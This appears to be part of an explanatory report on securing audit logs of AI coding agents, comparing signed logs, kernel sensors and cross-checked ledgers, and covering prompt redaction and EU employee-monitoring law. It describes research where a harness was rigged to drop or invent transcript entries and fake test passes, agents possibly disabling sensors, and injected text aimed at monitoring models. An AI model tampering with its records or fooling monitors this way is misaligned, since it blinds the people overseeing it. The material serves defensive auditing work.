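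Settings installed through device-management software are harder to tamper with, because the operating system can stop the user from editing the file. The company still has to lock the right settings. For example, Anthropic explains that fixing the log server's address overrides any other address a developer has set, but the switches that turn each kind of export on or off are separate settings. The clerk's employer would also have to check which policy covers Cowork, because Cowork sessions don't fetch the server-managed settings for Claude Code.

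### Remedies and their assumptions

Each remedy protects part of the record and relies on something that the company has to check:

| Remedy | What it protects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Centrally managed settings | Collection stays on | The harness applies the settings, and neither the user nor the agent can change them |
| Prompt export to another machine | Entries already sent | The harness wrote them correctly, and they left before anyone changed them |
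| Append-only or signed log | Entries already written | The writer was honest, and the signing key or a recent checkpoint is out of the attacker's reach |
| Kernel sensor outside the agent's account | The system record | The agent has no administrator rights, and its actions go through the monitored kernel |
| Comparison of the two records | Detection of missing or invented entries | The writers are independent and cover some of the same actions |

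Faster export leaves less time to alter a local file before the company has a copy. Uber's sensor collects transcripts once an hour, which gives a script up to an hour to edit them, while Claude Code exports batches every five seconds.

Signed logs usually rely on a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. If someone deletes a paragraph from entry 40 of a transcript, that entry's hash will no longer match the copy in entry 41. The attacker could recalculate every hash from there to the end, so somebody else needs to hold a later hash for comparison.

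Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, solve this by publishing hashes on a public blockchain. Their recorder combines the hashes of a batch of events into one value, *M*, and calculates

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function, *t* is the batch number and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each *R* depends on all the earlier batches, so removing one breaks the sequence. Recording added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the values for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. The recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on whom to trust. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

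These protections don't ensure that the entries are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder can't guarantee entries written after an attacker takes over the computer, and that it isn't meant to ensure completeness. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and making it write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified all 28 records as intact.

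*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders outside the agent that number the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If entry 41 disappears, the jump from 40 to 42 shows that it is missing. The numbering can't reveal actions that never pass through a numbered channel, because they leave no gap.

A kernel sensor doesn't rely on the harness to report accurately. Sysdig describes its kernel record as one a compromised agent can't tamper with, according to Help Net Security. That is plausible when the agent is run by an accounts clerk without administrator rights. Programmers often have those rights, and an agent that could use them might be able to stop or reconfigure the sensor. The sensor also protects only its own record of effects, so the record of the clerk's request would still depend on the harness.

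### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison of records most thoroughly. Their outside log, which they call a ledger, covers the traffic between the harness and the model, as well as the processes started and files changed on the computer. They check for ledger entries missing from the transcript, which are omissions, and for transcript passages with no counterpart in the ledger, which are inventions or rewrites.

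In the strictest test, the researchers finalized all the rules before 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, using only the exceptions listed in advance, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never appears in the traffic. Adding exceptions for such cases reduced the false alarms to one. A company would probably have to do similar tuning for each harness, and again whenever a harness changed its transcript format.

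The GPT-5.5 runs took place in a sandbox that could reach the internet only through the logging program. Few office laptops are restricted this way, and the ledger would not record traffic that took another route.

Traffic logs can also contain false results. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the transcript, so the traffic log contained the false result. But the ledger also had the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. A copy of the model's traffic, like the one AgentSight collects, therefore cannot replace a record of what ran.

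On the clerk's laptop, a monitor could match the shell commands in the transcript with the processes that the harness started. A Python process without a matching command might mean that someone had deleted an entry, but many mismatches would have an innocent explanation. The process might be housekeeping by the harness, like Codex's 96 checks of the Linux version. The transcript also never contained an event for opening the credential file, so the absence of that event isn't evidence of tampering.

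*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The mail gateway shows four e-mails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three, even though its signature is valid. The agent may have sent the fourth e-mail by a route that nobody logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper's method leaves the question undecided until another record identifies the sender.

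The researchers also prove, under stated assumptions, that such a claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. If the record of approvals is complete, one well-documented e-mail without approval refutes the firm's claim. To confirm it, the firm would need evidence that no e-mail is missing. Similarly, the clerk's employer could show far more easily that the agent opened the credential file than that it opened nothing else.

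### Hostile text in the record

A transcript of the injected run contains the white paragraph, so a monitoring model that analyses the transcript reads it too. An attacker could include text meant for the monitor as well as the agent. Li and colleagues respond to this risk at Uber by pinning the versions of the detector's model and prompts, and by rerunning their benchmarks before any update. The reruns should catch an update that makes the detector easier to fool, but they don't stop a new kind of hostile text from fooling the current version.

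Whether invented text in a record misleads a monitor may depend on the question the monitor is asked. Dai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 14 aider records that contained an invented sentence. It quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time they asked what had happened, but flagged all 14 records when they asked whether the record was faithful.

*HANSARD* keeps agents out of the recording step, so the text being recorded can't affect how it's recorded. A company can do the same by having ordinary code collect and compare the records, and giving the model that analyses them read-only access. Hostile text could still lead the model to a wrong verdict, but the model couldn't change the evidence, so a person could recheck it.

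### How much of the prompt to keep

A central log of prompts creates another copy of any sensitive information employees give an agent, which a curious administrator or an intruder could read. A clerk might mention an illness while asking the agent to draft an e-mail, or paste in a password or a client's contract. Uber's system found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that employees had inadvertently shared outside the company.

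The obvious way to protect the record is to store less in it. The term "redacted" can be misleading because it covers different amounts of removal. By default, Claude Code redacts the whole prompt and records only its length, whereas Uber removes only secrets.

| What the company keeps | What it can still do | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Show when someone submitted a prompt and under which account, and group the actions that followed | Working patterns |
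| Length, plus commands and file paths | Also find reads of key files and unfamiliar tools | File names, and any password typed into a command |
| Text with secrets removed | Usually compare the actions with the request | Personal and client matters that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Full text | Compare the actions with the exact request | Everything the person typed |
| Full requests to the model | Also look for the hostile text that influenced the agent | The same, plus the files the agent read |

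If the record keeps only the length of a request, nobody can check whether the agent's actions matched it. The clerk's request has 44 characters and gives the agent no reason to open the credential file. The request "Send the password file to the bank's portal." also has 44 characters, but it requires the agent to open that file.

Removing secrets is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has shown how well it works on prompts. The high precision of the filter in Uber's hooks doesn't show how many credentials it missed, and Li and colleagues give no error rates for the separate scanning of stored data. A filter that looks for passwords also won't recognise a sentence about someone's illness. Filtering can also remove evidence. If a filter deleted bank account numbers, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had paid the right supplier. Replacing each number with its own placeholder, used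 wherever that number appears, would let the reviewer check whether the accounts match.

Uber keeps nearly full sessions and relies on controls to protect them. Automated scanning removes secrets and tokens where possible. Uber encrypts the data in transit and keeps it for 13 months. Only security staff can access it, and each has only the access their work requires. Legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before Uber deployed it.

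Elastic's log contains no prompts, but the company still regards it as a detailed record of how individual engineers work and hides it from most of its security staff. Before the rollout, Elastic published an internal page listing what it collected, why, and who could search it. It reports no objections to the idea of keeping the log.

A company might prefer to keep the full text only for riskier teams, such as finance. Claude Code's server-managed settings can't do this, because they apply to everyone in the organisation. The company would need different settings files on different machines.

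It could also keep the text encrypted. Bindschaedler and colleagues store only hashes and basic details in the main log, and encrypt the content separately with a different key for each event. An investigator who needs three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. The clerk's prompt could stay encrypted until a sensor detected that the agent had opened the credential file. Deleting the encrypted text later wouldn't break the hash chain, so a company could delete personal data on time and still protect its logs from changes. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read every event in it. The design also doesn't suit a monitor that has to compare every action with the prompt in real time.

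### Employee monitoring under EU law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers prompt logs that can be linked to an employee. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting the logs. It must tell employees what it collects and why, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Collecting everyone's full prompts is therefore harder to justify if commands and file paths would serve the purpose.

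Consent is rarely a sound legal basis for monitoring at work, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. For example, when a company delivers a logging hook to Claude Code through server-managed settings, an interactive session prompts the user to approve it, and the program exits if the user refuses. Employers more often rely on a legitimate interest such as security, which they must weigh against the intrusion. They may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment first.

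The European Court of Human Rights considered similar monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An engineer had exchanged private messages on an account he had opened for work, although company rules banned personal use, and his employer had read them. The court found a violation of his right to privacy because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether he had known about the monitoring in advance, how far it went and whether something less intrusive would have worked. A rule against personal prompts therefore wouldn't by itself entitle the clerk's employer to read them all.

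National law may require more than notice. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the council takes part in decisions to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A company with a works council would normally need its agreement before logging prompts. The AI Act also allows member states and collective agreements to protect workers further.

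The AI Act's own duties on logs and worker information apply only to high-risk systems. The amendment of July 2026 postponed them:

| Duty | Who has it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it | The same dates |
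| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Deployer that is an employer | The same dates |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the 2027 date, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives both dates. The European Commission has enforced separate transparency rules since August 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the part of these rules most relevant to employers requires labels on deepfakes and some AI-generated publications. It doesn't require anyone to log prompts.

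Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so an agent that combines invoices probably isn't, but the monitor might be. Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, which could cover a product that scores the clerk's conduct from prompts and tool calls. A plain log without AI analysis wouldn't fall under that heading. It's less clear whether a detector that looks only for stolen passwords would.

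If the monitor were high-risk, the six-month minimum would apply to the logs the monitor itself generates, as far as the employer controls them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* reproduces the wording, which lets other laws, especially data protection law, set a different period. The minimum therefore doesn't permit an employer to keep every prompt for six months. It also doesn't settle whether a period like Uber's 13 months would be acceptable in Europe, where the employer would have to show that it needed the data for that long.
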